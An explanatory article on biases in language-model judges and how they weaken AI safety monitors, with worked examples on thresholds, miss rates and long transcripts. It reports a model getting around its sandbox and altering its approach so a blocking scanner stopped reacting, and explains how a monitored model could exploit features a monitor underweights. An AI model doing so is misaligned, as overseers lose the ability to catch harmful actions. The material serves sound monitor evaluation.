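# Biases of language-model judges and their effect on monitoring

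## Judges, monitors, and what a bias does to a monitor

A language-model judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) used to score, compare or classify text or actions produced by models or people. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to produce scores for training other models, and to check an AI system's actions before it takes them. A judge in that last role is a monitor, and its score determines whether the action goes ahead, is stopped or waits for a person to review it.

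Language-model judges may favour the answer that comes first, the longer answer, or one they wrote themselves. Researchers have catalogued such biases since 2023, mostly by having judges compare chatbot answers. A monitor works under different conditions, so some biases that distort a chatbot ranking hardly affect it, while others that look small in a ranking can make it miss a good share of the harmful actions.

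### How a judge works

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name. They wanted to evaluate answers to open-ended questions, which have no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, and older metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference text, but neither method can distinguish a good travel blog post from a dull one. Paying people to judge is slow and expensive, so they used strong models instead. GPT-4's preferences matched those of human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched one another.

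Turning a model into a judge mostly means writing a prompt. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a work on aggregating judges' verdicts, lists the parts that its scoring prompts share: an instruction that names the evaluator's role and the criterion, the context (a source text, a question or a dialogue), the candidate to score, sometimes a reference answer, and an output format that requires a single number in a stated range. A judge of summaries, for instance, might be told to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5, then be given the article and the summary, and return a 4. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found that some developers expand the criterion with detailed rubrics, lists of principles and examples that humans have already graded, while others train the model further on past verdicts. The survey includes safety assessment among the uses, either with an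 off-the-shelf model that follows a written policy or with a small model trained for the purpose.

Li and colleagues write judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidate items and returns a result R. In single-item judging (n = 1), the judge scores one item. In pairwise judging (n = 2), it picks the better of two items or declares a tie.

Pairwise judging and single-item scoring fail in different ways. A pairwise judge can compare each answer with the other, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), summarizing earlier work, reports that pairwise judging agrees better with humans. The same summary gives its drawbacks. Pairwise verdicts are influenced more by superficial traits such as length and tone, they depend on the order of the two answers, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers (a hundred answers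 make 4,950 pairs). Single-item scoring takes less compute, but it is more easily fooled by adversarial responses, meaning text written to win a high score. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adds that a judge without a reference answer struggles to score objectively, because the surrounding context easily influences it.

A pairwise verdict can also rest on a very small difference in score. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, took 29 tasks with two good answers each and had two small OpenAI models judge every pair 50 times and score every answer 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the mean scores of the paired answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still named winners when asked to choose. This matters when applying published bias figures to monitors. When two answers are nearly tied,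 an irrelevant feature that shifts a score by a fraction of a point can decide the winner, so a large effect on pairwise win rates may correspond to a small change in a single score. The harm from that change depends on what the score was before.

### What changes when a judge becomes a monitor

Monitors of this kind are in everyday use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one in Claude Code, its programming agent (an agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans by default use a model-based classifier, instead of asking the user, to approve or block the agent's riskier commands. An update of 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic supports the change with an experiment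 in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The gap is very wide, although the human figure may be too low for careful engineers, because the testers were not guarding their own systems and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During internal use, the model did things that tests before deployment had not caught, such as getting around the restrictions of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it was supposed to work). OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, and can pause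 the session and alert the user.

The monitored model is the AI system whose outputs and actions a monitor reads, and the transcript is the record that the monitor reads. Depending on what the monitor's designers choose, a transcript may include instructions, actions, tool results and the model's stated reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the Claude Code classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Its prompt is similar to the scoring prompts above, but longer. It consists of a fixed template on how to work out what a command really does and how to interpret the user's authorisation, plus more than twenty default rules on what to block.

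Such a monitor looks for rare events, unlike a judge in a chatbot ranking. For its first evaluation, Anthropic could collect 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees but only 52 real cases of what it calls overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. To collect each case, an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to catch and label it. The classifier let through 17% of the overeager actions, or about nine, and a standard confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

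Rarity also makes plain accuracy useless. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports the same warning from Google's guidance on auditing judges: when most items in a test are fine, a lenient judge looks accurate while it fails to find errors. Google recommends measures of agreement that correct for chance. The correction can be large even where the outcomes are not rare. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions that Zheng and colleagues had published, and found that 85% raw agreement with human experts there corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the raw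 figure leaves out.)

A monitor usually scores one transcript at a time, so an effect that depends on the order of two candidates cannot arise in its original form. But the monitor also has nothing to compare the transcript with, and it has the other weaknesses of single-item scoring. It also matters whether a monitor judges single actions or whole sequences. Anthropic's classifier rules on each action before it runs, taking earlier messages and commands into account, whereas OpenAI argues that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

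A monitor also has a threshold, the score at or above which it raises a flag. An error of half a point in one score barely changes an average in a ranking, but in a monitor it can let a harmful action run by moving the action's score below the threshold. If the score stays on the same side, the error has no effect. Anthropic's classifier answers yes or no without giving a numerical score, but its instructions act as a threshold. A fast first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and the user decides.

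Finally, the author of the transcript may be trying to get a particular verdict. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, hostile instructions in a file or web page have hijacked it (prompt injection), or it pursues a goal of its own. The last case includes scheming, in which a model pursues aims its overseers would reject and hides this from them. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. However, a model can work against a check without scheming. OpenAI reports that its long-running model, when an automated scanner blocked it, changed its approach so that the scanner would no longer react, and stated this purpose openly to the user and in its reasoning. This was not scheming, because the model hid nothing, but it still shaped the material that the scanner would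 read.

Anthropic deletes the agent's own prose from the transcript "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". Including that prose and the tool results made the classifier worse on the overeager cases, and Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing was part of the cause. Bias in a judge that ranks chatbots misleads people who read the ranking, but bias in a monitor may benefit whoever is being monitored, and a model might even deliberately produce the feature that the monitor favors.

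### Bias, random error and plain inability

A judge has a bias when its verdicts systematically depend on a feature that is irrelevant to what it is judging. A judge can also give wrong verdicts for other reasons.

Some errors are random. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same judge can give different verdicts on identical material. Yagubyan measures this with the flip rate, the share of repeated runs that depart from the majority verdict:

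FR = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

where N is the number of runs and the n's count the verdicts for the first answer, the second answer and a tie. The mean over both judges was 13.6%, very unevenly spread: each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions and never wavered on eight or ten others. Yagubyan had chosen closely matched answers on purpose, so the figure is more of a stress test than a typical value. Repetition reduces this kind of error. On average it took a majority vote over 11 runs to recover the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. The study is small, and both judges come from one company, but the principle doesn't depend on the exact number.

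If every run of a judge has the same bias, averaging fifty runs gives a more precise estimate of the biased value but does not remove the bias. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found that two of their 21 judges gave almost the same verdicts on every retest (reliability above 0.95) yet favoured one position in the answer order by more than ten percentage points over an even split.

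Inability is a different problem, in which the judge knows too little, or the transcript contains too little, for the harm to show. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced the failures to 3 of 20. GPT-4 was a 2023 model, and current models can do the arithmetic it got wrong. But GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately and was misled by the answers in front of it, so an apparent inability can have another cause.

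In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged consent. It treated a vague request such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), or an earlier approval of a similar action, as permission for something the user had never agreed to. Whether this counts as a bias is arguable. Permission does bear on whether an action is allowed, but permission for a different action doesn't. If the mere presence of such permission lowers the suspicion score, it affects the monitor in the same way as any irrelevant feature.

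The practical way to test for bias is to change only the feature in question, keep the content fixed, and run the judge on both versions. *Justice or Prejudice?* runs each judge before and after introducing a possible source of bias and measures how consistently the decision stays the same. Each version must be run repeatedly to separate the feature's effect from noise, because a single verdict might have flipped anyway. A verdict that stays wrong in every version points to inability, and the remedy is a better model or a fuller transcript.

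### Measuring a monitor

Two numbers describe a monitor at a given threshold. The miss rate, often called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful transcripts that it does not flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Anthropic's two-stage classifier shows the same tradeoff. The cautious first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

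Since both numbers change with the threshold, researchers often compare monitors by a third, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of harmful transcripts flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC. Its weakness is that it averages over all thresholds, including those that are impractical because they would stop a third of all actions.

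### A worked example

Suppose a monitor gives transcripts suspicion scores, and the scores of harmless transcripts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful transcripts are also normally distributed, with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The operator can tolerate interrupting 1% of harmless work, so they set the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of harmless transcripts exceed. The monitor misses any harmful transcript that scores below this threshold, which is 0.674 below the harmful mean, so it misses 25% of them.

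Now let some irrelevant feature lower the score by 0.5. Everything depends on which transcripts carry it.

| Situation | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 2.326 | 1.0% | 25% | 0.983 |
| Every score 0.5 lower | 2.326 | 0.2% | 43% | 0.983 |
| Every score 0.5 lower, threshold moved | 1.826 | 1.0% | 25% | 0.983 |
| Only harmful scores 0.5 lower | 2.326 | 1.0% | 43% | 0.961 |
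| Only harmful scores 0.5 lower, threshold moved | 1.826 | 3.4% | 25% | 0.961 |

If every transcript carries the feature, the shift is uniform. The miss rate rises to 43%, but the false alarm rate drops to about 0.2%, and an operator who watches ordinary traffic will notice that the monitor is raising fewer alarms. A uniform bias is a calibration error, and lowering the threshold by the same 0.5 corrects it, restoring both original rates.

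If the feature is rare in ordinary traffic but present in every harmful transcript, the harmful scores shift while the harmless scores stay where they were. An operator who sets the threshold by the false alarm rate still sees the intended 1% and has no reason to change the threshold, but the monitor now misses 43% of the harmful transcripts. Moving the threshold does not solve the problem, because the two groups of scores are now closer together. Lowering it to 1.826 restores the old miss rate but raises the false alarm rate to 3.4%.

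At realistic transcript volumes, lowering the threshold to offset the selective shift adds many false alarms. If 100 of a million transcripts are harmful, the unbiased monitor catches 75 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Under the selective shift, it catches 57 with the same number of false alarms. Lowering the threshold until it catches 75 again raises the number of false alarms to about 34,000, so the operator catches 18 more harmful transcripts but interrupts harmless work about 24,000 more times.

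In an intermediate case, where half of the harmless transcripts also carried the feature, the operator could lower the threshold to about 2.15 without exceeding 1% false alarms, and the miss rate would be 36%. A feature is therefore most dangerous to a monitor when it has a large effect on the judge's scores and is rare in ordinary work.

A test before deployment probably would not reveal the problem. Suppose a tenth of the developer's harmful transcripts happen to carry the feature. The measured miss rate is then 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 43%, or about 27%, and the measured AUROC is 0.981, against 0.983 for a monitor with no bias. A developer would be unlikely to hold back a monitor over these results. With 52 harmful cases, the number Anthropic had, chance alone moves a measured miss rate of 25% by about six percentage points either way, so a difference of two points would be too small to detect.

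In general, the test understates the miss rate in deployment by (q − p) × (m₁ − m₀), where p and q are the shares of harmful cases that carry the feature in the test and in deployment, and m₁ and m₀ are the miss rates with and without the feature. In the example this is 0.9 × 18 points, or about 16 points. The gap widens quickly as the effect gets stronger. With a shift of 1.0, the miss rate would be 63% in deployment and 29% on the same test. The developer sets p when assembling the test set, but the monitored model determines q because it produces the transcripts in deployment.

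### When the test set and the traffic differ

The normal curves are a simplification. Many judges return whole numbers from 0 to 10, and their scores cluster at a few values, so a threshold can only move in coarse steps. But selective shifts do occur in real judges. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for programming problems and then rated whether the patches were correct. The ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a fresh conversation, but only 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings rose most for the patches that failed. A uniform shift could not have caused the drop in AUROC, because it would have kept the scores in the same order.

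If the scores followed the normal model above, which the paper does not claim, the drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 would mean that a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate missed 72% of the bad cases instead of 17%. AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, but a monitor that may interrupt only one harmless action in a hundred operates only at the low end of that range.

Khullar and colleagues also found that the usual test would have missed the problem. The same prompt formats gave an AUROC of 0.99 on patches written by another model. A developer who tested the monitor on a fixed collection of such patches would have judged it accurate and might have chosen a threshold that failed on the model's own work. The models were very unlikely to be scheming, as Khullar and colleagues stress, and nobody had picked a feature to exploit. The feature was present in few or none of the test cases but in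 all of the cases the monitor saw in use. The experiment used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues leave open how large the effect is in long sessions.

Published miss rates for Claude Code's classifier differ between test collections. Anthropic reports 17% on the 52 real overeager actions, 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, 11% on the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, and 7% on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Part of the spread reflects improvements to the classifier between the first two measurements and the others, and the rest comes from what each collection contains. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not estimate the miss rate on real traffic. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its long-running model: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

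An average over a fixed test set can thus understate the failure, possibly by a wide margin when the monitored model chooses which features appear. Developers can partly guard against this by reporting separate miss rates for harmful cases with and without a suspected feature (43% and 25% in the worked example). This requires someone to suspect the feature already, and it requires more harmful cases than developers tend to have. If a tenth of 52 harmful cases contain the feature, the miss rate for that group rests on about five cases.

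## Position bias

Position bias is a judge's preference for an item because of its place in the order shown. If a judge comparing two answers favors the one it reads first, or the one it reads last, the order in the prompt decides some of its verdicts. An evaluator can easily demonstrate the bias by showing the judge the same pair with the answers swapped and checking whether it still prefers the same answer.

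### Two measures

The position flip rate is the share of answer pairs for which the verdict changes when their order is swapped. (Yagubyan's flip rate, in the previous section, came from repeating the same prompt, so it measured noise.) The other common measure is the share of verdicts, pooled across both orders, in which the answer shown first wins. Without position bias this share should be half, so the bias is |P(first wins) − ½|.

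The two can disagree. Leave ties aside, and let a be the share of pairs for which the judge picks the first-shown answer in both orders, and b the share for which it picks the second-shown answer in both. Then

flip rate = a + b

P(first wins) = ½ + (a − b)/2

If a judge flips on 20 pairs out of 100, each time favouring the first answer, its flip rate is 20% and the first answer wins 60% of the time. If ten of those flips favoured the second answer instead, the flip rate would still be 20%, but the first answer would win 50% of the time and the judge would look unbiased by that measure. The first answer's win rate can never differ from 50% by more than half the flip rate.

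### Close calls

Peiyi Wang and colleagues documented the bias in 2023, in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, and Zheng and colleagues found it in their own judges the same year. Norman and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, put the flip rates at 25% to 50%. A judge that chose at random would have a flip rate of 50%, the top of that range.

To study what position bias depends on, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. They measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places, and how strongly the judge favours one position. Chance could not account for the bias, which varied a good deal between judges and between tasks. It depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two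 answers and only weakly on the length of the texts in the prompt. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that draws on this work, the bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

A simple model gives the same pattern. Let d be how much better answer X looks to the judge than answer Y, and β the advantage of being shown first, both on the log-odds scale. X then wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(d+β)) when it comes first and 1/(1 + e^−(d−β)) when it comes second. With β = 0.5, X wins 62% of the time in first place and 38% in second if the answers look equally good (d = 0), but 97% and 92% if X looks much better (d = 3). The same β changes many verdicts only when the answers look about equally good, so a judge's flip rate depends on how close the test pairs are as well as on its position bias.

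### Twenty-one judges in 2026

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in 118 runs, which produced about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled with expert preferences), JudgeBench (350 items where one answer is objectively correct), and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). One set of runs compared the judges with the human labels. Another, with 17 of the judges, repeated every MT-Bench and JudgeBench item three to five times in both orders. They measured P(first wins) for all 21 judges, but only on MT-Bench.

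The table shows eight of them. Test-retest reliability is the agreement of a judge with itself over repeated runs, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Distance of P(first wins) from ½, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
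| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

The mean flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, well below the older range. Small and cheap models tended to be more biased, though GPT-5.4, a leading model at the time, had a larger bias than GPT-4o-mini on MT-Bench.

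GPT-4o-mini flipped three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less often on JudgeBench. The model with d and β suggests that this is because a judge that can spot the error sees a large gap between a correct and an incorrect solution, while a judge that can't finds them about equally plausible.

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B have nearly the same flip rate on MT-Bench, probably for different reasons. About 5.7% of MiniMax's runs differed from its majority verdict, compared with 0.5% of Qwen's. By a rough calculation, two runs with the answers in the same order would disagree on about 11% of pairs for MiniMax and 1% for Qwen. So more than half of MiniMax's flips may be noise, while nearly all of Qwen's come from the change in order.

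The size of the bias is not known to the three decimals reported. For nine of the 17 judges with both figures, the reported distance is more than half the flip rate, which is impossible under the formula above. Ties could explain this, since a judge that often declares a tie picks the first answer less than half the time even if order has no effect on it. A formula that leaves out the division by two could also explain it. The figures are good enough to tell Qwen 3 8B from Claude Opus 4.6, but probably not to rank judges a few hundredths apart.

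Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of models that normally think before they answer. They had predicted a bias below 0.05 for three such models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below that level. This result is little evidence about whether reasoning reduces position bias, because the models could do little or no reasoning.

### Reliable, biased, and in 85% agreement

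Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges and also the largest position bias. Test-retest reliability cannot detect position bias because repeating a prompt keeps the answers in the same order. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict each time a prompt is repeated, but reverses every verdict when the answers are swapped.

Agreement with human labels can hide the problem too. The usual loading program for RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, and on that version the always-first judge would score 100%. Cohen's kappa is meant to catch this kind of thing. It is defined as

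κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the human each use every label. If the human label is always "first", p_e equals the judge's own share of "first" verdicts, and so does p_o. The numerator is then zero for any judge, good or bad. (For the always-first judge the denominator is zero as well, and kappa is undefined.) Norman and colleagues therefore placed the preferred answer at random, and obtained kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

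They attribute the low kappa on MT-Bench (about 0.48 at 85% agreement) to the three possible labels (first, second, tie), which put chance agreement near one third. But with chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 0.71.

The more likely reason is that the two numbers describe different sets of pairs. The 85% excludes pairs the human called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Suppose humans prefer the first answer in 400 of 1,000 pairs, prefer the second in 400 and call 200 ties. If the judge never declares a tie and agrees with the humans on 85% of the 800 decided pairs, it agrees on 680 of the 1,000 pairs, so p_o is 0.68. If it also picks each position half the time, p_e is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, and kappa is 0.28/0.60, or 0.47.

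The same 85% agreement can also give 0.48 without any ties if one verdict dominates. When the judge and the human each choose the more common of two labels 82.5% of the time, p_e is 0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71. A monitor whose traffic is mostly harmless has an imbalance like this or a more extreme one.

### The favoured place is not fixed

The direction of a judge's lean doesn't seem stable enough to measure once and subtract. In Yagubyan's experiment with closely matched answers, GPT-4o-mini gave the first answer the majority of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within chance. *BayesJudge* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare outputs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and found that it favored the second position instead. Among 329 pairs with an order-dependent verdict, it chose the second position in both orders 273 times and the first position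 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned further the same way, choosing the second position for 794 pairs and the first for one, although its bias on MT-Bench was modest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little lean either way.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with the work by Shi and colleagues, calls the bias negligible in current models. Five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured either position by at most 0.04 when they compared two identical answers and could declare a tie. But a judge that notices the answers are identical will call a tie, so the test is weak evidence about answers that differ and are about equally good, where Shi and colleagues' results suggest the bias has most of its effect. Soumik's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with JudgeSense, a benchmark the paper cites, on which eight of nine judges always chose the first answer in pairwise tasks.

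### Order swapping

The standard remedy is to run every comparison twice, once in each order. If the judge picks the same winner both times, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the comparison counts as a tie. This doubles the number of calls. The number grows much faster with more than two answers. Five answers have 120 possible orders, so in practice evaluators can only sample them.

Swapping improves accuracy modestly. In Soumik's tests, swapping alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

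Swapping also discards information. A judge that always picks the first answer would end up declaring only ties, which is unbiased but useless. On JudgeBench, where one answer is always correct, swapping would turn 38% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into ties. If a judge returns probabilities, averaging the log-odds over the two orders keeps more information. In the model above, d + β and d − β average to d, so the position bias cancels out. This works only if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

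Neither method corrects a bias that depends on the answer rather than its position. If a judge prefers the longer answer, or the one it wrote, it will choose that answer in both positions, and the two runs will give the same wrong result.

### What remains for a monitor

A monitor that reads one transcript has no first and second answer. Its prompt still has an order, though, and so does the transcript.

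A monitor's prompt usually names the possible verdicts, for example "true" and then "false", or a list of categories of harm. The evidence that their order affects a monitor is thin and indirect. The *Reward Modeling* survey lists multiple-choice questions among the tasks in which models favour an option because of its position. If a monitor did favour the first verdict named, it would probably do so on harmless and harmful transcripts alike, and moving the threshold would correct much of the bias. The operator can test for the effect by reversing the order of the options on a few hundred transcripts.

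An event's position within the transcript is a more serious problem. Martin and Roger measured its effect directly in *Classifier Context Rot*, testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors of programming agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before a subtly dangerous action, the monitors missed it 2 to 30 times as often as in the original, short transcript. At those rates, a monitor that missed 2% of such actions in short transcripts would miss 4% to 60% of them in the long ones.

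This comparison changes length as well as position. To separate the two effects, *Classifier Context Rot* also placed a single, obviously harmful command at different points in a long transcript. The monitors were worst at detecting it in the middle, and the effect was stronger without extended reasoning. In another test, with long harmless stretches on both sides of the action, the detection rate without extended reasoning fell to 5%, while Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Martin and Roger tuned the prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on harmless transcripts but did not measure that rate precisely, so differences between the three models may partly reflect how readily each one flags transcripts in general.

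In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found a similar pattern in guard models, which are small models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They placed a harmful passage at five points in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. In 250-word prompts, the guards caught the passage 6.7 percentage points more often at the two ends than in the middle. At 16,000 words the gap was 30.9 points. In model responses the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points, and the guards caught the passage most often at the beginning at every length. The guards differed widely. Three had gaps of around 40 points at the longer lengths, while two others were not markedly weaker in the middle.

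Most of the loss at greater lengths came from dilution by harmless text. As the harmless text around the passage grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful inputs caught fell from 76% to 25%. When Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. In six of the guards, the model's attention to the passage at the point of decision dropped by a factor of three to five, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe". Average accuracy on harmless inputs barely changed, so the effect resembles the selective shift in the worked example, which the false alarm rate does not reveal.

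Not every study finds that models perform worst in the middle of a long input. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), LLaMA-3 detected harmful sentences best at the beginning of a 1,500-token text and worst at the end. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through 16,000 tokens and found that their position had little effect on how safely GPT-oss-120b responded, though the study tested refusal rather than monitoring.

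Other studies of long transcripts measure the effect of length more than the effect of position. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) always put the decisive detail at the midpoint. Two of its seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict this drop. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied the position in *Paranoid Monitors*, but their main results compare lengths. Beyond 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful and harmless transcripts of bank transfers almost the same suspicion scores. This was partly because it began to rate harmless transcripts as suspicious, the opposite of the guard models' error.

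Order swapping doesn't work on a transcript, because reversing the steps changes what happened, for example by putting a request for permission after the deletion it was about. An operator can, however, change where the monitor stops reading. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that detection improves when the monitor checks the transcript repeatedly as it grows, so that each action is recent during at least one check. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code is designed to work this way, judging each action before the action runs. Reminders after every tool call also helped the monitor catch obvious harmful commands, but not subtler ones deep inside a padded transcript.

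Chen and colleagues instead split the text into small chunks and had the guard judge each one. At 32,000 words, this raised the average F1 score of six guards, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms, from 40 to 78 out of 100. On the shortest texts, it lowered the score by about one point. The harmful passages they used could be recognised without context, but an agent's harmful actions often can't be. For example, the chunk in which an agent deletes a folder may not include the message in which the user asked it to.

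## Length, formatting and tone

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer text when the extra length adds nothing. Swapping the order of two answers does not correct it. Style bias is a preference for a format or tone when the content is the same, such as bullet points over plain paragraphs or a polite opening over a blunt one.

Both definitions hold the content fixed, because length and format often make an answer more useful. An answer that covers four causes of a disease is better than one that covers two, and it is usually longer. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. A judge that rewards these qualities is judging correctly, so the fact that longer answers win more often doesn't by itself show a verbosity bias. To distinguish a judge that rewards length from one that rewards completeness, a researcher needs pairs of answers in which the extra words add nothing, and preferably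 also pairs in which they add something useful.

### Early findings and length-controlled win rates

Zheng and colleagues reported verbosity bias in 2023. According to *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a toolkit for auditing judges, Saito and colleagues found in the same year that length affected verdicts even after they controlled for quality. Norman and colleagues summarise the studies of that period as attributing 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to length and style.

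Dubois and colleagues responded in 2024 with length-controlled win rates, a correction for AlpacaEval, a chatbot ranking that uses a language-model judge. In simplified form, the method fits

log-odds(A beats B) = q + λℓ

to many verdicts, where q is the advantage of model A over model B, ℓ is the difference in length between their answers, and λ is the weight that the judge gives to length. Setting ℓ to zero then estimates how often A would win if the answers were equally long. If A wins 60% of comparisons and its extra length contributes 0.3 to the log-odds, the corrected win rate is about 53%.

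When longer answers really are more complete, λ as defined above also includes part of that advantage, so the correction penalises a model for being thorough.

### Two measurements from 2026

Two studies published in 2026 reach very different conclusions about whether verbosity bias still exists. In their study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues used the natural answers in MT-Bench to compute the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers (first minus second). The correlation did not exceed 0.011 for any judge. They recommend that developers who validate judges stop emphasizing verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts, though they caution that they tried only one prompt and one measure.

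Soumik deliberately varied length by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write a base answer to each of 50 questions and an expanded version meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

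A second set of 25 pairs compared a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and the full answer was the correct choice. A third set compared the same content in markdown (simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose, with each pair shown in both orders. A positive score on this third set means the judge preferred markdown.

All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. The first column of figures below comes from Norman and colleagues, and the rest come from Soumik.

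| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict, natural answers | Length score, expanded answers | Full answer preferred to cut version | Markdown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

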